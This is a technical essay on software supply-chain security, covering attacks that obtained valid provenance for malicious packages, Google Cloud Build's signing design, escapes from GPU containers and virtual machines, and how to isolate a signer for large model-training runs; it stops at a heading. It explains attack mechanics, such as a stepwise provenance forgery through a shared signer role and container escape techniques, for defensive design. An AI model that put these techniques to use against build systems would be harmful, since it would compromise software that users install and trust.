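### Stolen signing authority and subverted builds in 2026

Attackers can get a malicious package with valid provenance by stealing the authority to sign or by getting the authorised build to produce something malicious. Signing separately from the build prevents only the theft. In December 2024, attackers used two similar methods to abuse the authority to publish Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. Houwing recounts that they released four versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The project's own release workflow built two of them from files the attackers had tampered with, and the attackers uploaded the other two themselves with a token that still worked.

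The clearest case of token theft in 2026 was the 11 May attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. They had poisoned a shared cache to get malicious code into the release job, which had permission to request identity tokens because it published to npm. npm accepts such a token in place of a stored password. The code took a token from the runner and used it to publish directly. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. OSV's security advisory, *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), confirms that the attackers used the project's legitimate publishing identity and left the workflow file unchanged.

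The packages carried valid provenance with the right repository, workflow and branch, so a verifier who checked the certificate would have confirmed those details and still installed malware. Several reports described the provenance as Level 3. SLSA rejected this because the signatures were valid but the platform behind them met only Level 2.

Separate signing would probably have stopped this attack as it was carried out. If only a later job that ran no project code or cached files had been able to request tokens, the malicious code could not have published anything. Both releases failed their tests, so the later job would not have started. TanStack's maintainers admit that this was lucky. Malware that didn't break the tests could have got into the packages during the build, and a separate signer would have signed them. Preventing that takes isolation between builds, which Level 3 also requires.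 Such isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache too.

An outside researcher reported the packages within about 20 minutes, but the worm still infected more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. It collected cloud and GitHub credentials from machines that installed it. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply its users. On that evidence, the intrusion did not compromise any build of Grafana's software.

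An earlier attack, on the vulnerability scanner Trivy, targeted credentials in general. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP stole a privileged token from the project in February and, on 19 March, pointed most of the version tags of two Trivy actions at malicious code. Other projects that referred to the actions by tag then ran this code in their own jobs, where it took secrets from the runner's memory along with cloud keys. The attack spread to other projects, including LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Any of these jobs that could sign provenance also put its signing authority at risk. A separate signing job would have protected that authority but not the cloud keys in the job where the scanner ran.

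In September, by contrast, an attacker subverted an authorised build without needing to steal a signing key or token from it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker had gained push access to the main branch of dforge-mcp, a package that runs as a server for AI tools. They changed the release workflow so that any push would start it and it would publish unattended, and added a one-line loader that led to a remote shell. GitHub ran the altered workflow, which built and published the release. It remained the latest version for about 35 minutes, with valid provenance that named the attacker's commit.

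Nothing in this provenance was false. CloudSEK described every action in its report as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key", where the key was the maintainer's access. Even a perfectly isolated signer would have signed the same statement. Someone who read the commit named in the provenance could have found the loader, though it was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. CloudSEK recommends an alert for changes to the events that trigger a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have given 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish by itself.

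Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code-generation package in August, all with valid provenance. The provenance doesn't show whether the attackers stole signing authority or subverted the build, since both leave the same kind of signature.

*New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a malicious workflow in tens of thousands of GitHub repositories, including some of Uber's. GitHub treats a planted workflow as a legitimate part of the repository. If the workflow requested a signing certificate, the certificate would name the planted file. A verifier who expects the usual release workflow would therefore reject the result, but one who checks only the repository would accept it.

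The same month, Worty and Madder disclosed with OpenAI's permission that they could have used exposed secrets and a compromised build to control what the company published as its Codex package (*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, 2026).

### GitHub's countermeasures

GitHub (2026) published a security roadmap for Actions in March, and between then and July it shipped changes to Actions and npm, several of which make it harder to get malicious code into a release build. According to GitHub, workflows that handle untrusted events can now read the shared cache but not write to it, which closes the route the attackers took into TanStack's release job. By default, the standard action for fetching source code no longer fetches an outsider's code in the situations that attackers most often exploit. Administrators can also restrict who may start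 workflows and which events may trigger them.

Other measures limit what an intruder can do with stolen credentials. Under npm's staged publishing, introduced in May, a new version isn't released until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, so a token stolen from a runner is not enough to release a package. Staged publishing would have held back TanStack's malicious versions, and also the September release unless the intruder had the maintainer's second factor. In this respect it does more than separate signing does, because it adds a human decision after the build. But it doesn't affect signing, so a thief could still obtain valid provenance for a file and distribute that file outside npm.

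GitHub is also building a network firewall for its runners that sits outside the runner's virtual machine. GitHub says that an attacker with root inside the machine can't change it. Level 3 applies the same principle to the signing key. So far the firewall is a technical preview that only logs traffic. Even once it can block connections, a job that signs and publishes will need access to Sigstore and npm, so the firewall can't easily distinguish legitimate requests to those services from requests by malicious code in the same job.

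The roadmap also includes scoped secrets, which GitHub would release only to a particular branch, environment or workflow, keeping them from a planted or altered workflow. It doesn't mention limiting a secret to one step of a job, and a job's authority to sign attestations comes from its permissions anyway, not from a stored secret.

Much depends on whether projects turn these protections on, since Houwing notes that many are optional for existing organisations. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that the automatic changes are the moderate ones, while staged publishing is still optional. It also reports that developers disagree over whether npm should have let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. The build job could not reach a key on the author's own computer,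 but this approach would bring back the long-lived keys that GitHub set out to eliminate. One developer replied that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well". The same is true of any signer that accepts whatever the build produces, even if it runs on a separate machine.

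## Signing by the platform operator in Google Cloud Build

In both GitHub designs, the signer runs in a job that the customer's workflow starts, and the maintainer must give that job permission to request identity tokens. Google Cloud Build, which runs builds on Google's machines, needs no such permission for its provenance. Google's control plane starts the build, collects the digest of the output after the steps finish, and signs the provenance with Google's own key.

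The main argument for this arrangement is that the control plane started the build from a known configuration and source, so it can fill in the repository, commit and parameters from its own records. The customer's code only has to supply an output. Customers also don't write a signing step, so they can't put it in the wrong job. GitLab's backend signs on the same principle in the design that Mishaev describes.

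### One container build from push to check

Suppose the maintainers of good/my-package move their releases to Cloud Build and ship the program as a container image. They keep a configuration file, cloudbuild.yaml, in the repository. It lists the build steps, each with a container image to run and its arguments, and its "images" field names the image the build will produce. The maintainers also set requestedVerifyOption to VERIFIED. According to Google Cloud's *Generate and validate build provenance*, this turns provenance on and makes the build fail if provenance is missing. A trigger connected to GitHub starts the build when someone pushes a commit.

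Cloud Build creates a new virtual machine for every build and destroys it afterwards, according to Google Cloud's advice on protecting builds. The build steps run as containers on this machine. One step might run the project's tests and another might build the image from its Dockerfile. All of the project's code runs here, including code from its dependencies.

After all steps succeed, Cloud Build pushes the declared image to Artifact Registry, Google's package store, and saves the image's digest in the build's record. According to the API documentation on pkg.go.dev, the push uses the credentials of the build's service account, the non-human identity under which the build acts. A malicious step could change the image before the push. Falsifying the digest as well would gain the attacker nothing, according to SLSA's argument about forged digests.

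Google signs the provenance after the build finishes. In a sample that Google Cloud publishes, the provenance record is dated four seconds after the end of the build. According to its name, the signing key is in a Google Cloud project called "verified-builder", while the build ran in "my-project". The signed statement is stored with the metadata of the customer's project. Someone with enough permissions in that project might delete the statement or add a false one, but could not put Google's signature on the false one.

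A user can check the provenance with slsa-verifier, the SLSA project's verification tool. They download the provenance with Google's command-line program and give slsa-verifier the file, the image's digest, the expected repository and the expected builder. The tool's Cloud Build functions, listed on pkg.go.dev, check the signature, the builder, the source address, the subject digest and the readable summary that accompanies the signed statement. The user must identify the image by digest because someone could point a tag at a different image between the check and the first run.

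slsa-verifier supplies Google's public keys itself, but users can also fetch one and check the signature by hand. (Google's sample command fetches a key named builtByGCB, although the accompanying text says that a key named provenanceSigner made the signature. Users should take the name from the provenance they are checking.)

The attacker from the opening example gains little by moving to Cloud Build. A build triggered from evil/my-package gets provenance that names evil/my-package. If the attacker uploads the source from a laptop instead, the provenance lists a storage bucket address, which doesn't match a GitHub repository either. SLSA recommends GitHub triggers because a verifier can't learn anything about version control from a bucket address.

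A dishonest maintainer is more likely to succeed, because they could build a secret branch of good/my-package and the provenance would still correctly name the repository. In May 2024, SLSA's documentation listed slsa-verifier's branch and tag options as working only for GitHub builders, although the tool's code has functions for both in Cloud Build. To be sure, a user can print the verified provenance and check the branch and commit directly.

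### Which fields Google fills in

Google Cloud's *Build Type* page for ordinary builds sets out where each value in the provenance comes from.

| Value | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Repository, branch and path of the build configuration | The customer, through the trigger |
| Source to build, if it differs from the above | The customer, through the trigger |
| Substitutions (named values passed in at the start) | The customer |
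| Full build configuration, if submitted by hand | The customer |
| Trigger address, project and build numbers | Cloud Build |
| Commit, and digests of the step images | Cloud Build, by looking them up |
| Builder ID, start and finish times | Cloud Build |

Cloud Build writes all of these into the provenance, including the ones the customer chose. It records a substitution even if the build never uses it. If a customer overrides a platform default, the override appears among the external parameters, so a verifier won't mistake it for something Google determined. Level 3 requires this completeness. According to a December 2022 guest post on SLSA's blog, Cloud Build already met the requirements for isolated builds, but its provenance reached Level 3 only after Google added the configuration file's path and all user-controlled parameters.

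The builder ID for ordinary builds is a web address ending in "GoogleHostedWorker". According to pkg.go.dev, slsa-verifier's code for the version 1.0 format accepts only this ID. Builds defined as Tekton pipelines, an open-source format, use other IDs. Google Cloud's *Build Type* page for these pipelines assigns "GoogleBuilder" to Level 2 and "GoogleIsolatedBuilder" to Level 3. A verifier that treated every Google builder as Level 3 would overrate some builds.

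Google's sample output also contains a slsa_build_level field set to 0, although Google claims Level 3 on the same page. The field is outside the signed statement, and Google does not explain the value there. This is a good reason to follow SLSA's advice and take the level from the verifier's own table.

Since May 2026, a customer's build step has been able to add information to a signed attestation. The step stores the data, and Cloud Build attaches it in an attestation once the build has completed, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Build release notes*. Google Cloud's *Verify image provenance*, a guide for people who build operating system images, includes a sample configuration in which the step records the base image and gives the attestation its own type. This need not break the rule against injected contents, because SLSA lets the tenant's steps supply some optional fields, and the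 separate type lets verifiers distinguish the step's data from Google's records. But Google's signature proves only that the step supplied the data, and a malicious step could name a base image it never used.

### Which builds get no provenance

Cloud Build generates no provenance for an image that a build step uploads with "docker push". The control plane can attest only to outputs that pass through it, and a step that pushes its own image bypasses the stage where Cloud Build records the digest.

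Builds without the VERIFIED setting may also end without provenance. Google Cloud's API reference does not guarantee that Cloud Build will try to generate provenance for these builds, and they still succeed if the attempt fails. In April 2024, Google Cloud described provenance as automatic for ordinary builds, but builds assigned to a region got none unless the customer used the VERIFIED setting. Missing provenance causes no error, so a project may not notice until a user asks for it.

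Cloud Build also produces provenance for Go, Java, Python and Node.js packages that customers upload to Artifact Registry. Since March 2026 it can also upload generic artifacts, which may be files of any kind. The guide for operating system images shows signed provenance attached to these artifacts. Cloud Build could presumably do the same for a file of model weights.

However, the guide's command-line instructions for checking this provenance need an extra step to verify the signature. They only download, decode and print the attached file, so someone able to replace files in the repository could show the user any text.

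### What a build step can reach

Google controls the signing key, but customers still have to secure part of the build. Google Cloud's *Statement of shared responsibility for security* makes Google responsible for the control plane, for a fresh and isolated environment for each build, and for authentic provenance when the customer has configured it. Customers are responsible for their source code, the container images they run as steps, the permissions of the service account, and making sure that build scripts don't leak the credentials available to the build.

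Those credentials can be powerful. Until June 2023, Cloud Build's default account let any build list the project's private logs, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. Orca Security, a cloud security company, had warned Google that attackers could use the account's permissions to tamper with images in the registry. Google responded by removing the permission to list private logs, which did not affect access to the registry, and Orca Security called this a partial fix.

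A malicious step that can write to the registry can replace a published image with a backdoored one, and anyone who then downloads the image by tag will run the backdoor. But the replacement has a different digest, so the genuine image's provenance doesn't cover it, and a user who checks the provenance first will reject it.

Since August 2023, a build that runs under a service account the customer chose has also been able to obtain identity tokens signed by Google. A malicious step could use one to prove that it acts for that account, and perhaps to get a signing certificate in the account's name. A verifier who expects the signature of Google's builder would still reject anything signed in the account's name.

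None of these credentials gives access to the provenance key, because the key is in a project that Google owns. A customer can give a service account any role in the customer's own projects, but no role in Google's. For the older provenance format, slsa-verifier's pattern for regional key names, shown on pkg.go.dev (2024), matches only keys in Google's verified-builder project, so it would not match a key with the same short name that a customer created elsewhere.

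Giving the steps root access doesn't change this, as long as the virtual machine holds only the customer's credentials. If Google's software on the machine held a credential that the signing service accepted for signing arbitrary documents, a step that took over the machine could forge provenance. Customers cannot inspect the control plane to rule this out.

### A key the pipeline can use but not copy

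Cloud Build customers can also sign with their own keys, and one Google Cloud tutorial shows how this exposes signing authority. *Create a Binary Authorization attestation in a Cloud Build pipeline* adds a custom build step that signs container images for Binary Authorization, a Google product that stops a Kubernetes cluster from running images without an approved signature. The private key stays in Cloud Key Management Service, which signs on request. To let the step make requests, the customer gives the build's service account the signer role.

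The tutorial's example has three steps. The first builds the image, the second pushes it to the registry, and the third requests a signature from the key service and stores the attestation. Only the third step is meant to sign, but the signing role belongs to the service account that all three steps run under.

Suppose good/my-package used this arrangement for its provenance, with a final step that writes the provenance document and has it signed. The project also runs a test step, and one of the test tool's dependencies is malicious. An attacker could then forge the provenance as follows.

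1. The malicious code in the test step obtains an access token for the build's service account.
2. It writes a provenance document that pairs the clean commit with the hash of a backdoored program.
3. It asks the key service to sign the document.
4. The key service finds that the account has the signer role and returns a valid signature.

The final step does not need to run. The attacker now has a statement of the form (*P*, *Y*) without extracting the key. The arrangement fails Mishaev's test, because a compromised job can produce a trusted but false attestation. It also breaks the Level 3 rule about fields, because the customer's steps write the whole document. The access token arguably also breaks the rule about secret material, because it authenticates the signing request and the build environment can reach it. Adobe's hardware module had the same weakness in 2012.

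The attacker may not need to get code into good/my-package. Following the tutorial gives a Google Cloud project's default Cloud Build account the signer role across the whole project. If an organisation builds several repositories in the project under this account, a malicious build of any one of them can get a signature on provenance that names another repository. This is the same forgery as in the opening example, except that the attacker sends a request to the key service instead of reading a key file.

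The tutorial's attestation is meant to show that an image came through the organisation's pipeline, and Google does not present it as SLSA provenance. The attestation can show this if the organisation trusts every step of every build that uses the account. An organisation that wants its own signature without that assumption could give the signer role to a different account, used only by a service that runs no project code and checks Google's provenance before signing. Many customers need no key of their own to control deployments, because Binary Authorization policies can verify Google's provenance signature directly.

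### What Google claims and what outsiders can check

As of August 2026, Google Cloud claims that Cloud Build's provenance can meet Level 3 under versions 0.1 and 1.0 of SLSA. It first claimed Level 3 in September 2022, and provenance in the version 1.0 format became generally available for triggered builds in June 2024. The claim doesn't cover the later versions 1.1 and 1.2, but this probably matters little in practice. Among other changes, version 1.1 clarified the status of SLSA's attestation formats and added a procedure for checking verification summaries, and version 1.2 is backwards compatible with version 1.1.

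Customers who need more control over their workers can rent a private pool, a set of build machines reserved for them. Google Cloud's *Private pools overview* explains that Google hosts and manages these machines too, so they differ from GitHub's self-hosted runners, whose owners control the host. In 2024, builds in private pools got no provenance by default, but the VERIFIED setting enabled it. The Level 3 claim is about Cloud Build in general and plausibly covers private pools, though a cautious verifier would ask Google to confirm this. Private pools don't solve the problem of accelerator nodes. Google's release notes from mid-2021 to August 2026 list new machine types for the pools but none with GPUs or TPUs.

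Cloud Build requires more trust from users than slsa-github-generator does. When slsa-verifier accepts provenance from slsa-github-generator, it prints the address and version tag of the workflow that signed it. Anyone can read the workflow file at that tag to see how it separates the build from the signer. For Cloud Build, slsa-verifier confirms the name GoogleHostedWorker, which has no version number in the version 1.0 format. Google could therefore change its signing software and the provenance would look the same.

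The difference is smaller than it appears, because users can read GitHub's workflow file but can't inspect the rest of the system, including the software that keeps its virtual machines apart and issues its identity tokens. With Google's design, users also don't have to trust Sigstore's certificate authority or whoever controls the version tags of a little-maintained repository.

In March 2026 Google fixed an authorization vulnerability in Cloud Build, and in August it fixed another in comment control, a setting that can hold back builds of outsiders' pull requests until a maintainer approves them with a comment. Google's release notes describe each fix in one or two sentences. They do not mention the signing key, but they give too little detail for a customer to work out what an attacker could have done.

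Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a false statement signed with Google's key. A project that uses slsa-github-generator can search Sigstore's public log for releases it never made. Cloud Build keeps its provenance with the customer's project, where reading it requires a Google Cloud login. If someone misused Google's key to sign a statement about good/my-package and sent it straight to a victim, the project's maintainers would have no public record to search.

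## The case for a signer outside the accelerator node

In Cloud Build, a customer's build step can have root in its virtual machine without reaching Google's signing key, because the key is in a project that the customer can't enter. One way to get the same separation for training code is to run the signer outside the accelerator nodes, the servers with GPUs or similar chips that run the code. The code can then have root on every node, as long as no node holds a credential that the signer would accept.

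The signer's records must also be out of reach of root on the node. A signer copies a run's repository, commit and settings from a job database. If an attacker with root on a node can edit that database, they can change the commit and get the signer to certify it without access to the key.

If the signer runs outside the accelerator node, an attacker who takes over the node can still ruin the model or report the hash of a different file. But they can't get a signature on a statement that names a repository or commit the platform didn't use for the run.

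### A demonstration on small models

Google (2023) argued that signatures and SLSA provenance, which already protect conventional software, would also help secure machine-learning models. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept in Sigstore's model-transparency project, applied the idea to training. Its example repository trains a model on CIFAR10, a standard set of small labelled images, using TensorFlow or PyTorch, and generates provenance for the saved file. The GitHub version used slsa-github-generator, so signing took place on a different machine from training. A second version ran on Google Cloud with the build system Tekton.

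The developers suggested that a service could check a model's provenance before offering the model to users. If someone found a vulnerability in a training framework, provenance would also show which models to retrain. But they left accelerators and runs longer than a few hours to future work. GitHub has since introduced hosted runners with a GPU, so the same workflow could probably train somewhat larger models. A large run, though, needs many machines that exchange data constantly. Organisations schedule such runs on their own clusters or a cloud provider's, so the signer has to work there too.

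Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a simpler approach, in which the training workflow itself obtains a short-lived certificate and signs the model. A public log then helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. But because signing happens in the same job as the build, the training code could sign any file as the company's model.

### What root can reach

How much has to move off the node depends on which system the code has root in. The table compares the three cases. The metadata service in the third row is a local network address where software on a cloud machine can fetch the machine's settings and temporary credentials.

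| | Root in a container | Root in a virtual machine with attached GPUs | Root on the physical host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Shared with the container, so a flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver may give control of it | Out of reach without a flaw in the hypervisor or the host | Full control |
| Node and cluster credentials | The job's own, unless the code escapes | All that are in the virtual machine | All that are on the host |
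| Metadata service | Often reachable, unless the operator blocks it | Reachable | Reachable, if the cloud offers one |
| Other jobs' identities | None without an escape | Those of any jobs in the same virtual machine | Those of every job on the host |
| Device firmware | Normally none | That of the attached GPUs, as far as the maker's signature checks allow | That of GPUs, network cards, drives and mainboard, with the same limit |

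Cloud clusters usually run containers inside virtual machines. Code that escapes a container gets root in the virtual machine, and needs a second escape to reach the physical host.

In Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many machines, code that escapes its container also gets the node's credential. Kubernetes normally limits this credential to the work assigned to that node, so an attacker can't use it to read the key of a signer on another node. But most clusters also run helper containers on every node, for example to install GPU drivers or collect logs, and the attacker gets their credentials too. If any of those credentials gives access to secrets across the whole cluster, putting the signer on another node doesn't protect its key.

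### Escapes from GPU containers

An ordinary container can't use a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access by running highly privileged setup code on the host while the container starts. Tenants usually supply their own container images, so this code handles untrusted files before the container's restrictions take effect.

In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz found a way to exploit this. The toolkit listed certain library files in the image and then mounted each one, making it available at another path. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the next file on the list with a link to the host's root directory. When the toolkit reached that file, it mounted the host's entire file system inside the container. The container had read-only access to the host's files, but it could still send commands to Docker, the program that manages containers on the host. Wiz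 used this to start a new container with full control of the machine.

Read access alone would have been enough to steal a signing key stored in a file on that host. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed the rest. Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers, and at some of them an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stronger container isolation system, although the last step to controlling the host needed some adjustment.

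Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another escape, made public in July 2025, that needed only a three-line Dockerfile. One of the toolkit's setup programs ran with elevated privileges on the host but accepted environment variables from the container image. The image set the variable that makes Linux programs load an extra library, which let it run its own code as root on the host. GitHub's reusable workflows block the same technique.

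Another flaw became public on 1 July 2026, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), which rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, and its possible results include code execution and higher privileges. Like the 2024 flaw, it depends on something changing after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it.

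Both of Wiz's escapes happened in the toolkit's setup code before the training program started, so running that program without root would not have prevented them. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. A signer that shares a host with GPU containers would therefore fail SLSA Level 3 even if nobody had yet attacked it, as does SLSA's example platform with weak containers.

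### Escapes from virtual machines and through the GPU

Some build platforms already follow Wiz's advice. Manning's *This Shit Is Hard* explains how Chainguard, which supplies hardened container images, runs each package build in a small virtual machine inside a Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together). This makes an attacker who takes over the build less likely to reach the pod's identity credentials. It also requires cloud machines that can run one virtual machine inside another. Among Chainguard's cloud partners, only Google offered managed Kubernetes nodes that could do this, and only with x86 processors.

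Training code in a virtual machine also needs direct access to the GPUs, which could themselves give it a way out of the virtual machine. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows how an attacker who controls a GPU's memory can get root on the host, even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a device may access, is working properly. The GPU has to exchange messages with its driver through a region of memory that the IOMMU lets it access. The attacker overwrites messages there before the driver reads them, making the driver write four bytes to a kernel address the attacker chooses, which is enough to get root.

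The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports a related attack by University of Toronto researchers using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Starting from an unprivileged GPU program, the researchers got root on a machine with an RTX A6000 card, whose error correction was supposed to prevent this. During a day of hammering with error correction on, the card detected eleven errors it couldn't correct and missed one other. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, so an operator who watches the error counters should notice the attack.

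The tests used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Large training runs mostly use data-centre chips with a different type of memory, so the bit flips may not carry over. The driver weakness is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how the attacker took control of the GPU. But if a virtual machine has the whole GPU to itself, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so the attack only gives the tenant root access in the virtual machine, which the tenant already had. In a container, the same attack gives the tenant control of the host.

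Sharing one GPU among several virtual machines is riskier. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that on 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU drivers and in vGPU, its software for such sharing. NVIDIA rated at least one of the vGPU flaws critical.

Virtual machines with no GPU can leak too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that let code inside a virtual machine read the host's memory by sending specially made packets, each of which could return about 32 bytes. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai demonstrated the leak on the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company, and took control of a host on his own machines. There is no sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

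A private key for P-256, a common type of digital signature, is 32 bytes long. An attacker would have to find it among the rest of the host's memory, but could keep sending packets for as long as the virtual machine ran. A signer running as a separate program on the host, outside every virtual machine, would therefore still have been at risk. Yibelo's main reasoning tool was an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and such tools will probably make further escapes easier to find. It is safer to run the signer on a machine that never runs tenants' code.

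### A cluster controller that signs

Tekton Chains is a working example of an outside signer. It is a controller, a program that watches a Kubernetes cluster's records and acts when they change. According to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*, it monitors every Tekton task and pipeline run. When a run finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of its record, converts the snapshot to a standard format, signs it and stores the result. The task does not request the signature and needs no permission to obtain one.

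Chains still relies on the task to report what it produced. Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* explains that the task does this through specially named results, which Chains uses to find the outputs. SLSA Level 3 allows the task to supply this information.

Konflux, a build platform that uses Chains, claims Level 3 under SLSA version 1.0. Konflux's *Inspecting provenance and attestations* explains why. Only Chains has access to the private key, and it runs in a different namespace from the build steps. Each build runs in its own pod, which disappears afterwards, and the accounts shared within a project have reduced permissions.

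A namespace divides the cluster's records and permissions but doesn't determine which machine a program runs on, so Kubernetes may place pods from two namespaces on the same node. If Chains shared a node with a build, an attacker who escaped from the build's container could reach the key despite the separate namespaces. An operator can prevent this by running Chains on nodes reserved for it. On a GPU cluster this costs little, because the signer needs only an ordinary server.

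Verifiers also need to know which Chains installation they trust. Red Hat's *Using Tekton Chains for OpenShift Pipelines supply chain security* lists a default builder ID, tekton.dev/chains/v2, which every installation uses unless its operator changes it. A verifier can't use the default ID to tell a carefully isolated cluster from a single machine on which the builds can read the key, so it should tie the level to the platform's public key. The provenance can also be long. An example in Konflux's *Inspecting artifact attestations* runs to more than 2,800 lines, including the tasks' input parameters and results, so a verifier has to decide in advance which few fields to compare.

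Large training runs pose a more basic problem. Chains monitors Tekton's tasks and pipelines, but a different scheduler usually manages a job that spans many accelerator nodes. A Tekton task could submit the training job to that scheduler, wait for it to end and report the hash of the weights. Chains would then sign an accurate record of the task that submitted the job, without having monitored the training itself. SLSA permits this, but the provenance would have the same weakness as provenance from slsa-github-generator's generators. The signer has to read the training scheduler's own records to make a stronger statement.

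### Control functions on a separate card

Some clouds rent out bare-metal machines, which are whole physical machines without a hypervisor. The tenant has root on the host, so the operator can't safely run its own software on the main processors.

AWS moves this software onto separate hardware. In its Nitro design, dedicated cards in each server handle networking, storage and management, and AWS keeps control of them even when a customer rents the whole machine. Other operators can set up a similar arrangement with NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processors and operating system that can enforce network rules and run management software. The operator must configure the card so that the host can't administer it. Otherwise, anyone with root on the host could also control the card.

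The signing key is better kept on a central server than on such a card. The card mainly lets the operator load a chosen system image onto the machine, cut it off from parts of the network, and erase it after the job, all without the cooperation of the tenant's operating system. The signer can then use a record that root on the host can't edit to identify which image the platform loaded.

Vercel runs its sandboxes in small virtual machines on bare-metal servers that it rents from AWS. If Yibelo's full attack had worked in production, an attacker would have gained root on Vercel's host and any secrets Vercel kept there. But AWS already treats root on that machine as belonging to a customer.

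An outside control plane can also have flaws. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal machines. The most severe, rated 9.8 out of 10, was a hard-coded credential, and another was a missing login check on an important function. NVIDIA fixed them in version 2.0. If training code can reach a management service like this over the network, an attacker may not need to break out of the node. Nodes should therefore have no access to the management network, whatever software runs on it.

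### One run on 64 nodes

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes with eight GPUs each, and gives the training code root on every node. The code is in the repository good/my-model.

An engineer submits the run to a job service, which runs on ordinary servers and accepts requests only in a fixed format. The request specifies the repository and commit, the container image, a configuration file, the training data and the number of nodes. It may also specify a checkpoint, a saved state of the model from which to continue training. The job service stores the request in its own database and calls the scheduler to start the image on the nodes. The engineer has no account on the nodes and can't edit the database.

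When the run ends, the signer copies these values into the provenance as external parameters. It adds the container image's digest, which the platform looked up itself, and the run's number, start time and finish time. Level 3 requires the full list of external parameters, so the signer must also include any setting the engineer overrides from the command line, such as the learning rate or the data location.

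Training data falls partly outside this rule. SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, even at Level 3. If the engineer chooses a dataset in the request, the provenance must include that choice, but it can omit a dataset that the training code downloads itself and still meet Level 3. A company that wants users to know what went into the model should have the platform fetch the data and record its digest.

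At two bytes per parameter, the finished weights take up 140 GB. SLSA allows the nodes to hash the weights and report the result, but a server outside the nodes can check that hash quickly. A single processor core with hardware support for SHA-256 can hash one gigabyte per second, so the check takes 140 seconds. Reading the files over a 10-gigabit connection takes about two minutes and can happen at the same time.

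Moving the hashing off the nodes creates a new risk if other jobs can write to the same storage. Many training clusters share one file system across all nodes, and root on a physical host can sometimes act as any user of that file system. An attacker in another job could replace the weights after training ends and before the server hashes them. The signer would pair good/my-model's parameters with the attacker's file, which is the (*P*, *Y*) forgery again. The platform can avoid this by giving each run a storage area that no other job can write to. It can also have the nodes report their own hash, and it can refuse to sign if the server's hash differs, much as slsa-github-generator sends a file and its hash through separate channels.

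SLSA's guidance for assessors suggests that a control plane should not mount its own file system partitions in build environments. On this cluster, the job database and the signer's queue must therefore stay off the shared file system.

A model of this size is normally split into many files, perhaps 28 of 5 GB each. The provenance can list a digest for each file, or one digest for a manifest that lists them all. *SLSA for Models* encountered this issue with a TensorFlow format that saves a model as a directory. The project could generate provenance for every file, but verification had gaps, and the hashes did not match those from its model-signing tool. Its developers postponed full support until SLSA had a standard method.

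Each node needs credentials to read the training data and write to the run's storage area. It may also hold an identity token that names the run, as long as the signing service and verifiers don't accept that token as the signer's. A run of several weeks will have to renew these tokens, which is a nuisance. A node must never hold any other credentials.

| Credential to keep off the nodes | What an attacker with root could do with it |
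|---|---|
| The signing key, or any token or account role that the signing service accepts | Sign any statement |
| Write access to the job database | Change the recorded commit or settings before the signer reads them |
| The right to submit jobs for other projects | Start runs under another project's name |
| A cluster administrator's credential, or a helper container's token that can read all secrets | Read the signing key if the cluster stores it, or take over the signer |
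| Write access to other runs' checkpoints and outputs | Replace another model's weights before the platform hashes them |
| Passwords for the management network or the separate cards | Load altered software onto nodes that other runs use |

All 64 nodes belong to one build environment, so the rule also applies to a head node that coordinates the others. This matters because engineers often launch jobs from such a node and leave their own credentials on it.

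Suppose a malicious library in the training code takes over every node. It can insert a backdoor into the weights, or upload a different model and report that model's hash. The signed statement will still name good/my-model, the commit that includes the library, and the settings in the request. Even with root on all the machines, which hold 512 GPUs, the library can't make the statement name another project's code, and it can't sign anything about other runs.

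The attacker has much more time than in an ordinary build. SLSA's guidance includes the question of how long a compromised build environment could remain active on the platform. A compile may take ten minutes, but this run takes several weeks, during which the attacker can look for a forgotten credential or wait for a new kernel flaw. After the run, the platform must clear anything left on the nodes, including firmware changes, before it gives them to the next job.

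### Declared code and a person at a root shell

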